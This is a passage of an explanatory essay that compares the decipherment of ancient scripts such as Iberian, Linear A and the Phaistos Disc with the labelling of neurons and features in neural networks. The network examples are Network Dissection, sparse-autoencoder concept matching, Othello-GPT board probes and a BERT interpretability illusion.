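Programs can also pair words of a lost language with related words, or cognates, in a known one. Luo, Cao and Barzilay did this for Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language, and for Linear B in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (2019). In the harder tests, where many words had no cognate, their program correctly matched 65.9% of the Ugaritic cognates and 67.3% of those in Linear B. But they had given it Hebrew for Ugaritic and Greek for Linear B, so it did not have to choose the known language, a problem that had delayed Ventris for years. They also set the number of pairs it had to find, so it would have returned that many even for an unrelated language such as Basque.

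In their next study, *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the two languages were related. They wanted a method that would work on Iberian, a language written in ancient Spain between the sixth and first centuries BC. Scholars know roughly how to pronounce Iberian, partly from coins inscribed in two languages, but they have not deciphered it. Some have linked it to Basque. The inscriptions don't consistently separate words, so the program had to guess where words began and ended.

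For each stretch of an inscription, the program can propose a match with a word in the known language or leave the letters unmatched. It treats unmatched letters as random draws from the alphabet. For a match, it estimates the probability that each sound in the known word corresponds to the letter in the inscription. This probability is higher for similar sounds, such as *b* and *p*, than for changes that seldom happen, such as *k* to *m*. The confidence of the match is the product of these probabilities, adjusted for length. If a four-letter match has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the product is about 0.29, and its fourth root gives a confidence of 0.73.

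The closeness measure combines this confidence with coverage, the share of the text that the program matches. Coverage alone would be misleading because training penalizes the program for matching too little, which pushes it to find some matches in any language. Matches with an unrelated language should be poor and have low confidence. The researchers therefore plotted how much of the text the program matched at each confidence level for each candidate language. A close relative should have confident matches for more of the text.

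The first tests used texts whose relatives are known. The measure identified the closest relative of Gothic, an extinct Germanic language, and of Ugaritic. It also separated other languages of the same family from unrelated ones. The comparison languages included Hungarian, Turkish and Basque.

No candidate language matched Iberian much better than the others. Basque stood out somewhat, which Luo and colleagues attributed to similar sounds and a few shared number words. They reported no strong evidence for a relationship, in line with the prevailing view among scholars, whereas a method that output only the top-ranked language would have given Basque.

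A negative result like this could mean that the program does not work on Iberian, so the researchers tested it on personal names that appear both in Iberian inscriptions and, in Latin spelling, on a Roman bronze tablet. The program's ten best guesses included the correct name 60% of the time without information about the sound values, and 75% of the time with it. So the program could find real correspondences in Iberian.

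The result is limited because the researchers judged the curves by eye, set no threshold for what counts as a relative, and compared only a handful of languages. Hauer and Kondrak's distances could also have shown that no language was clearly closest, but Luo and colleagues added a check of how related and unrelated languages look on the measure, which gave them a baseline for the Iberian curves.

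### The Phaistos Disc

The Phaistos Disc, a clay disc from Bronze Age Crete, is stamped with 241 signs. There are 45 different signs, so each occurs about five times on average. With so little text, a reader who is free to choose the language and the value of every sign can produce almost any translation.

George Hempl read the Phaistos Disc in 1911 as a Greek text in which a prophetess dedicates spoils, with an order to put aside the best portions of an unroasted animal. Jean Faucounau also read it as Greek, but found a funeral hymn to a man called Arion. In 2004 a group of Dutch scholars published a reading of it as a letter to Nestor about land ownership, written in Luwian, a language of ancient Anatolia. F. G. Gordon translated it from Basque, as he had the Linear B tablets, and Georgiev thought it was Hittite. They also disagreed about which side came first and whether the spiral ran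 inwards or outwards. At most one of these readings can be right, and nobody has found another long text in the same script to test them on.

Hauer and Kondrak chose a Voynich passage of 241 characters, to match the length of the Phaistos Disc, from a section with drawings of plants. The Hebrew output included "farmer", "light", "air" and "fire", which they thought would suit a medieval herbal, though these words would suit many other books too. They acknowledged that their results might be artifacts of the freedom anagrams allow. Ancient Origins' *Was the Phaistos Disk Written in a Secret Script to Hide Sacred Texts?* describes a recent study that tries the sound patterns of Linear A on the disc, and its author also cautions that it is an experiment and not a decipherment.

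### Etruscan and Linear A

Reliable sound values do not solve the problem either. Mint's *Cracking the code* explains that scholars still have only a partial Etruscan vocabulary, collected from short funerary inscriptions.

Linear A is harder still. It shares about 60 signs with Linear B, according to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), so scholars can guess how those signs sounded by assuming that the Greeks kept the sound values when they adopted the script. Another 13 signs have no accepted value. Sounding out the words has not identified their language, and many inscriptions are inventories, which contain little grammar. Kondrak told Borschel-Dan that he found Linear A more interesting than the Voynich manuscript, but that there was too little of it for a computer program.

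In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A and said it records an extinct Semitic language. He began by guessing that a word in a prayer formula came from a Semitic root meaning "to dwell", then used AI-built programs to test the idea on the other inscriptions. Mint reports that he assigned values to 40 signs and compiled a lexicon of 408 words. AI Clambake, whose writer knows Di Mino socially, said experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work, and Mint still described it as under review in July. Cyrus Gordon had also argued in 1957 that the language was Semitic, but he did not convince most of the field.

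The programs let Di Mino check his guess much faster than Ventris could have, but he still guessed the language first. The size of his lexicon, 408 words, is poor evidence for that guess if he chose the values and meanings to fit a Semitic language. A newly excavated tablet with drawings beside the words would be a much better test, as the tripod tablet was for Linear B.

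## A vision network labelled from a fixed list of concepts

Hauer and Kondrak's Voynich program had to choose one of 380 languages. Researchers who name neurons in image-recognition networks similarly choose from a list of English words. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this systematic in *Network Dissection*, the starting point for later work that takes its labels from an annotated dataset. They compared each neuron with 1,197 visual concepts and labelled it with the best match. Unlike the Voynich program, their method could leave a neuron unlabelled if even the best match was poor.

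In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), some of the same researchers had shown crowd workers the image patches that most activated a neuron and asked for a short description. The workers could write whatever they liked, but networks were getting too large for people to label every neuron. With a fixed list, a program could label every neuron in any network and produce scores comparable between networks.

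### How a neuron gets its label

AlexNet, one of the networks in the study, sorts photographs into scene categories such as kitchens and coasts. Each of its neurons (the researchers call them units) applies one learned filter at every position in the photograph. The neuron's activations therefore form a rough map, with large values where the photograph contains what the neuron responds to.

To name neurons, the researchers needed photographs already marked to show where things were, so they combined five existing collections into Broden, a dataset of 63,305 images. Annotators had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel, while the names of scenes and textures applied to whole images. A program gave every pixel one of eleven color names. Each concept had to correspond to an English word, so the researchers merged synonyms and dropped distinctions such as "left" and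 "top". A pixel on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black", but the list has no concept for left legs.

The method treats a neuron as active wherever its activation is among the top 0.5% of its values across Broden. It then compares the active region with the region marked for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Here M is the set of pixels where the neuron is active in an image, L is the set of pixels marked with the concept, and the sums run over the images. The score ranges from 0, when the regions don't overlap, to 1, when they are identical. The concept with the highest score becomes the label if its score is above 0.04.

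Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 pixels in total. These numbers are invented:

| Concept | Pixels marked | Pixels in both regions | Pixels in either region | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 600 | 200 | 1,400 | 0.143 |
| table | 1,500 | 120 | 2,380 | 0.050 |
| ceiling | 4,000 | 150 | 4,850 | 0.031 |

The label is "lamp". If the list didn't include lamps, the label would be "table", because lamps often stand on tables and 0.050 is above the cutoff. If the list didn't include tables either, the neuron would have no label. So the same neuron could be named correctly, misnamed or left unlabelled, depending only on the list.

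The cutoff of 0.04 is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share only about 8% of each region's pixels. But a label with a low score can still be useful. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a neuron that scored only 0.09 for "airplane". As an airplane detector on a separate set of photographs, it was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

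### Neurons with and without labels

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 neurons. In the slides for their conference talk on the method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted 81 of them as object detectors, covering 40 different objects. Some of the other 175 were also labeled. On the project's website, Bau, Zhou and colleagues describe neurons in this layer that match textures, scenes, parts, materials and a color.

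The researchers also asked people to judge the labels, using an AlexNet trained on an earlier version of the scene photographs. For 194 of the 256 neurons, people agreed on a description that fit the most activating patches. Raters accepted the human descriptions of these neurons 91% of the time and the automatic labels 71% of the time. In the first layer, the rates were 82% and 37%. Bau and colleagues attributed the larger gap there to Broden having too few suitable colors and textures.

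*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of the study, breaks down the results for the last layer by type of concept. For the 23 neurons that responded to textures, raters accepted 96% of the human descriptions but only 39% of the automatic ones. For the 21 scene neurons, they accepted 86% of the automatic labels and 81% of the human ones. Part of the reason may be that Broden has 468 scenes but only 47 textures, though both groups of neurons are small.

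Some labels are too narrow. The program labeled one neuron "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". A neuron in another network was rated one of the best airplane detectors, but it also responds to white ellipsoids. Someone free to choose any words might have called it a detector of smooth white oval shapes, which would cover the airplanes as well.

### What a missing label can mean

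A neuron without a label may respond to nothing consistent or do nothing the network needs. Bau and colleagues (2020) tested which neurons mattered in a larger scene network, VGG-16, by setting them to zero one at a time and measuring how well the network still recognized each kind of scene. Neurons important to many kinds of scene matched human concepts better than those important to only one kind or to none. This suggests that some poorly matched neurons can be ignored, but a neuron that matters for only one kind of scene still helps the network recognize it.

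The neuron may also be polysemantic. If a network spreads "lamp" over five such neurons, none of them may overlap well with lamps. The 2017 study provides good evidence that the method misses concepts stored this way. The researchers randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new neuron was a blend of the old ones. The rotated layer carried the same information, and a network using it could classify scenes just as well, but the method found 80% fewer distinct concepts.

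The same experiment is also the best argument for the labels. If the list were so long that any direction would match some concept on it, the rotated neurons should have matched concepts as well as the original ones did. They did much worse, so the length of the list can't explain the matches, which depend on how the network's neurons are organized.

A neuron will also score badly if it matches a human concept that is missing from Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge this, and they planned to add more concepts. In the 2020 study they replaced the hand-drawn outlines with those of a computer vision model that could mark 1,825 concepts. The 512 neurons in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 93 of them. A longer list will help only with concepts that people have already named, because nobody can outline examples of an alien representation in advance.

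A neuron may also go unlabelled simply because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a neuron is active only on sky, in 0.5% of all pixels, while sky covers 20% of them. Its score for "sky" is only 0.5/20, or 0.025, so it gets no label.

Bau and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with human concepts, so their score does not distinguish a neuron with a clear but alien meaning from noise. Calling both uninterpretable makes this limitation easy to forget. Networks that learned without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture neurons but few object neurons. Bau and colleagues concluded that such training is much weaker at producing interpretable concepts. That is true by their definition, but those networks might also have had concepts that Broden lacks.

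However, human concepts can appear without human labels in training. The 2020 study applied the method to a network that had learned to generate pictures of kitchens without annotations. In one layer, 19 neurons matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects.

### Pool tables and horses

A label depends on the photographs as well as on the list. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on the same scene network, using two of the collections inside Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Altogether 123 neurons passed the cutoff both times. Here are five of them, with their scores:

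| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 384 | washer (0.04) | bicycle (0.20) |

The differences in the first two rows are harmless, but about half of the 123 neurons had labels that differed as much as those in the other three rows. The count is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix. Seven neurons were labeled "pool table" with ADE20k, but with Pascal their labels were airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV.

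Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the 69 neurons in the appendix and found only seven that scored above 0.04 for both of their labels, which suggests that most of them don't respond to both concepts. A neuron might instead respond to something the two kinds of object share. Washing machines have round doors and bicycles have wheels, so neuron 384 might respond to circles, but this is a guess that can't be confirmed from either label.

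The two collections contain different kinds of photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible. This difference also affected the probes that the researchers trained for 32 concepts, separately on each collection. The probes generally recognized their concepts well, but the two directions found for the same word were nearly unrelated. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

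Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing photographs similar to those the network was trained on. By their measurements, ADE20k is the closer of the two collections, which would favor "pool table" for neuron 239 even though "horse" has the higher score. They tested the method on only one network, so the share of unstable labels could be quite different in others. Still, anyone who had used only one collection could not have seen that half the labels were in doubt.

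They also question whether the network builds its answers from the concepts people would use. Another labeling method explained the prediction "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. But simple classifiers trained on a network's activations recognized all five less well than the scene network recognized bathrooms, which makes it doubtful that the network recognizes a toilet first and then infers a bathroom. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the network had been trained to recognize bathrooms but not toilets.

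### Editing one attribute at a time

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to SAEs trained on two vision networks, CLIP and DINOv2. Their concepts are 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and 80 kinds of everyday object. A feature is either on or off for a whole image, so they compare sets of images rather than regions within images.

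They also work in the opposite direction from Network Dissection. They start with an attribute and look for features that match it, allowing several features for one attribute, because SAEs often split a concept. Their score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of the images where the features fire that have the attribute) with recall R (the share of the images with the attribute where they fire):

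F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose 100 images show a striped belly, and feature A fires on 60 of them and on nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 is 0.75. The program then looks for a feature that covers the remaining 40. If feature B fires on 30 of them and on 10 other images, the pair's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. The program stops when adding another feature no longer helps or, in the main experiments, after three features.

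A larger dictionary makes chance matches more likely, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. The Voynich comparison lacked this control.

A feature could still match a concept only because it responds to something that often appears with it. To test this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute of a photograph, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After checking, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If the matches are right, changing a plain breast to a spotted one should switch on the features for "spotted breast" and switch off those for "solid breast". The test score is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in those for the removed one. It was near zero for untrained SAEs and clearly higher for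 trained ones.

Some matches that looked good by F1 score did poorly on the edited images. For one type of SAE on the bird images, the match score kept rising as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while the score on the edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, the four images that most activated the feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. If the feature responds to tennis rather than to balls, removing the ball from a picture of a tennis court should leave the feature active.

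This test improves on measuring overlap because it separates an attribute from its usual surroundings. It is imperfect, because features matched to unedited attributes also changed, by 0.21 on average for the birds, on a scale where 1 would mean they switched every time. It also tests only what activates a feature, since Klotz and colleagues leave steering to future work.

The test also needs a list of attributes, because someone must name an attribute before the image generator can change it. The network may not make the same distinctions as the annotators. For "orange upperparts", the matched features picked out orange birds, but three of the top four were orange underneath. The features may represent orange plumage well, but those three birds count as errors under the annotations.

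The matching starts from the attributes, so a feature that is not selected for any attribute is never tested. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these unmatched features represent backgrounds or low-level visual properties and matter to how the network represents images. They leave the question open, and a longer list of bird attributes would not settle it if the features match nothing that people have named.

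## A board-game network probed for black and white

Researchers can work out the exact state of every square on a game board after every move, so if a network keeps track of the board, they can check its activations against the true state. Nobody has a similarly complete list of what a photograph contains, which is part of the reason Klotz and colleagues could not say what their unmatched features stood for. Researchers studying a board game still have to choose words to describe each square, and in the best-known experiment of this kind, the obvious words, "black" and "white", made a simple representation look complicated.

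### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same color. The trapped discs then change color. Because a move can flip discs several squares away, a list of past moves immediately shows which squares are occupied, but not the color of the disc on each one.

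In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start of the game. They didn't give the network the rules or show it a board, and the tokens didn't indicate which squares were neighbors. Because the moves were random, the network could learn which moves were legal but not which were good.

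The network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time on games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had only memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. This removed a quarter of the game tree, but the error rate was only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues from this result that the network is unlikely to be a look-up table, since a table would have had no entries for the missing games.

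### Black, white and empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Some were linear, meaning that they used only weighted sums of the activations. Others were nonlinear, with a hidden layer that let them combine the activations in more complicated ways. For comparison, the researchers trained the same probes on a network with random weights. These are the lowest error rates across the eight layers:

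| Probe | Network with random weights | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe clearly detected something the network had learned in training. To test whether the network used it, Li and colleagues gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

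They concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This mattered beyond Othello because sparse autoencoders and steering both rely on the assumption that features are directions in activation space. If the color of a disc was not a direction, that assumption might be wrong.

The linear probe's 79.6% accuracy suggests another explanation, that the probe may have been good at telling discs from empty squares but almost useless at telling black from white. About half the squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc at random would be right about 75% of the time.

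### Mine, yours and empty

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, expected features to be directions and was suspicious of such a powerful probe. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes his search for interpretable neurons, a project of about 20 hours. Some neurons fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when a certain square was white and the next one along a diagonal was black, and on even moves when the colors were reversed.

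Describing this neuron in terms of black and white takes two rules. Because black normally plays the odd moves and white the even ones, a single rule can replace both: the first square holds an opponent's disc and the second holds a disc of the player about to move. The neuron also seemed to activate only when the square at the near end of the same diagonal was empty. Together, these conditions make the empty square a legal move.

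Nanda's proposal was that the network records whose disc is on a square, from the point of view of the player about to move. The start of a game shows how this differs from recording colors. At first D4 and E5 are black, and D5 and E4 are white. Black plays C5, which traps D5 and turns it black. White answers with C6, which traps D5 along a diagonal and turns it white again. Suppose that the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours":

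| Square | Color after black's move | Stored value (white to move) | Color after white's move | Stored value (black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | −1 | black | +1 |
| D5 | black | −1 | white | −1 |
| E4 | white | +1 | white | −1 |
| E5 | black | −1 | black | +1 |

White's move changed the color of D5 but left C5, E4 and E5 as they were. The stored values for those three squares all changed sign, and the value for D5 stayed the same.

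This explains why the linear probes did so badly. Call the stored value *v*, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then

color = *v* × *t*

A linear probe can add *v* and *t* with any weights, but it can't multiply them. Suppose it labels a disc black whenever *av* + *bt* is greater than some cutoff *c*. A disc is black when *v* and *t* are both +1 or both −1, so *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b* must both be above *c*, which requires *c* to be negative. A disc is white when *v* and *t* have opposite signs, so *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* must both be at or below *c*, which requires *c* to be zero or more. No choice of weights and cutoff can satisfy both conditions. A nonlinear probe can, and Nanda guessed that Li and colleagues' probe had learned to combine ownership with whose turn it was.

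He also found that a linear probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, was almost perfect on those moves. It worked reasonably well on the other moves if he reversed its answers. Anyone could have run this test with the original labels, "black" and "white", and it would have exposed the problem.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea more systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, on the network that Li and colleagues had trained. The table gives the best accuracy in any layer:

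| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler kind of probe did slightly better than the more powerful one had done with the old.

The new directions also made editing the board much easier. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a multiple of the direction for "mine" to the activations in each layer:

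*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *x* is the original activations, *p* is the direction for "mine" on that square, and α sets the strength of the edit. After the edit, the predicted moves contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.723 with no edit and 0.12 with the older method. Adding the direction for "empty" could also erase a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

In any one position, turning a white disc black is the same change as turning "yours" into "mine", or the reverse if white is to move. Li and colleagues' successful edits were therefore good evidence that the network used a representation of the board, but they supported both sets of labels equally. To distinguish the labels, someone has to compare positions with different players to move, because the direction for "mine" stays the same across them but the direction for "black" has to be reversed.

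The correction was not obvious beforehand. As Nanda understood it, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing colors from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored both studies, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear. As with Ventris's change from Etruscan to Greek, most of the earlier measurements remained valid under the new interpretation.

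### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

Would a better control have caught the mistake? The best-known control for probes comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang were concerned that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of reading the answer from the network. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The tags were unrelated to anything in ELMo's training, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's tag.

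They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear with only ten hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The first two probes were about equally accurate at finding parts of speech, but the larger nonlinear probe did nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by accuracy could also mislead. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, yet selectivity was higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make each word easier for the probe to identify.

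The control task also has a weakness. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is pure memorization, so the control is a poor match for the real task.

For Othello-GPT, the network with random weights served a similar purpose. The nonlinear probe had an error rate of over 25% on that network, so it could not have been working out the board from the moves without what Othello-GPT had learned. That answers Hewitt and Liang's worry, but it doesn't show that "black" and "white" were the right labels. Othello-GPT had already done the hard part, keeping track of who held each square, and the probe only had to allow for whose turn it was. The colors would probably have passed a control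 task too.

Even with the right label, a probe can find information in a layer where editing that information has little effect. Hazineh and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that in deeper networks the linear representation of the board generally became clearer in later layers. But editing the representation changed the predicted moves only at certain layers, and the network seemed to start using it about halfway through its layers.

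### Is "mine" the network's own concept?

"Mine" and "yours" are also human words, and they suggest a player who owns the discs. Othello-GPT does not play for either side. It predicts black's and white's moves in turn, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024), which repeated the probing and achieved nearly perfect edits, describes the same variable using the color about to place a disc and the color that has just placed one. This description is clumsier, but it does not suggest ownership.

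The two descriptions pick out the same discs in every position, so no probe could distinguish between them. The experiments support a claim about how the variable groups the discs. Nanda and colleagues found more evidence for that grouping in the network's attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier moves. Some heads drew only on every second move, so they collected the moves of one side, either the player about to move or the opponent.

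Nanda and colleagues describe the black-and-white labels as an example of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", and they doubt that there is always a fact about which feature is natural. They give the example of a network that calculates gravitational forces. Newton's law uses the square of the distance between two objects, so a neuron in the network might store that square. A physicist could call the same activations a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

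That seems right about distance, but the Othello case leaves less room for choice. The label "black" requires adding that the direction reverses after every move, and knowing whose turn it is before making an edit. "Mine" requires neither, so it describes the variable better in the ordinary scientific sense of explaining the same measurements with fewer assumptions.

Nanda wrote that the network was "alien and unintuitive" until he thought in terms of my color and their color. The variable does match a human concept, which a short English phrase can express, but researchers had misnamed it. Nanda and colleagues call this representation perfectly sensible in hindsight because the game is symmetric. If every color on the board is swapped, the two players' legal moves are swapped too.

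The new labels didn't cover everything either. When Nanda and colleagues trained probes for squares that had just changed hands, they found another variable, "flipped", which the probes detected with an F1 score of up to 0.97. They then tried to undo a flip by subtracting its direction from the activations. The average number of errors, judged against the altered board, fell from 1.686 to 0.486. They had not expected this variable. A person could use such information to update the board one move at a time, but a network with eight layers has too few to do this over a 60-move game. They would not have found "flipped" if nobody had thought to train a probe for it.

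The end of the game was harder to explain. If the network computed the board first and then the legal moves, the board should have been readable in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves were often readable first. With few squares left, the network may use shortcuts, such as whether an empty square has the player's own discs around it. It still used its representation of the board in these positions, because editing that representation changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 for no edit.

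### One board, or many local rules?

Later work has therefore asked whether Othello-GPT has a model of the game or a large collection of rules that each cover a few squares. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the network as having learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) also accepts that there is an internal model, but cites evidence that the network relies on brittle rules of thumb as well, so the internal model explains only part of the network's behavior.

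The most detailed evidence about the rules comes from Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They give an example from earlier work of a neuron in layer 1 that marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if A4 was the last move and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is correct if the move at A4 has just trapped two discs against a disc on D4, but the rule doesn't check D4 and is wrong if that square is empty. A network could still represent the board accurately by adding up many rules like this, with some correcting the mistakes of others.

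To find such rules automatically, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, such as "Is E2 mine?" In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When the researchers replaced well-described neurons with the predictions of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed those neurons instead, its performance fell sharply.

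Singh and colleagues also tested whether the rules applied to particular patterns. A move can be legal because of discs along a diagonal, for example, or because of discs along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different one did. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions with the matching pattern and 7.9% of those with a different one. The neurons clearly do some of what their trees describe. But the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of the positions where it should have depended on those neurons, and Singh and colleagues conclude that their account is missing other mechanisms.

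These findings are consistent with the network using both a board and a set of rules. Local rules in the early layers could build the record of who holds each square, and rules in layers 5 and 6 could then use that record to find legal moves. This would fit both the successful edits and the trees, though it doesn't account for the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues suggest that some neurons follow longer rules or respond to continuous quantities. They also mention circuits, described by Maar, that carry changes of ownership from move to move without following rules of this kind.

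Some of those neurons may instead follow short rules that use terms the trees were not given. The trees were given only whether a square was mine, yours or empty, whether it had just been played, and whether it had just been flipped. Singh and colleagues could include "mine" and "yours" because Nanda had already found them. If they had used "black" and "white" instead, with no information about whose turn it was, many of the 913 neurons would probably also have seemed to follow no short rule.

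## People who labelled the same network differently

Singh and colleagues' decision trees could use only the terms researchers gave them. A person reading a neuron's examples can use any words, so she should be better at recognizing something unexpected. But two people may still label the same neuron differently. They may have seen different examples, as happened with the language model BERT, or know different concepts, which probably contributed to a dispute over some small networks trained to multiply.

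### One neuron, three labels

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, asked whether single neurons in BERT had meanings that people could recognize. They took 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 activations in BERT's last layer for a marker that precedes the sentence and often serves as its summary. They then listed the ten sentences in one collection that most activated a given neuron.

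Here are some of the top sentences for neuron 221:

| Collection | Top sentences | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Wikipedia passages | A football club's stadium talks, a pilot ramming a German bomber and a band's new contract, each starting with a date | Historical events, or sentences that start with a date |
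| Novels | Characters taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat | People taking things out of bags and pockets |

Each label fits the collection it came from, and nothing in that collection would make a reader doubt it.

To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and marked any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Two people read each set. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences.

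| Sentences | Both readers found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The last row shows that the readers were not simply finding patterns everywhere. The patterns in the neurons' sentences were also stronger, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences, compared with about 5 in the random sets. But the patterns changed between collections. Across the four, the readers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron, even after merging labels that meant the same thing.

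In BERT, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. A clear pattern in a BERT neuron's top ten examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of the network, because an arbitrary direction would probably have produced a pattern too. In AlexNet, however, Bau and colleagues lost most of the matched concepts when they rotated the neurons.

### Why almost any direction looked meaningful

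Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation starts with the fact that BERT tends to give similar activations to sentences on similar subjects. Each collection of sentences is therefore like a cloud of points in which neighbors resemble one another. The ten sentences furthest along a direction lie at one side of the cloud. They are often neighbors, so they have something in common regardless of what the direction represents.

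Another collection of sentences forms a different cloud of activations, with different subjects at its edge. The activations from the four collections overlapped so little that a simple classifier could use them to identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. Ramaswamy and colleagues later found something similar in vision, where the same neuron was labelled "pool table" using one set of photographs and "horse" using another.

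To test the explanation, the researchers compared how close a neuron's top sentences were to one another with how close each was to its nearest neighbors. On a scale where 1 would mean a perfect match, sets with a pattern scored 0.026 and sets without one scored 0.010. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both scores are so low that it is hard to say how much of the illusion the explanation accounts for.

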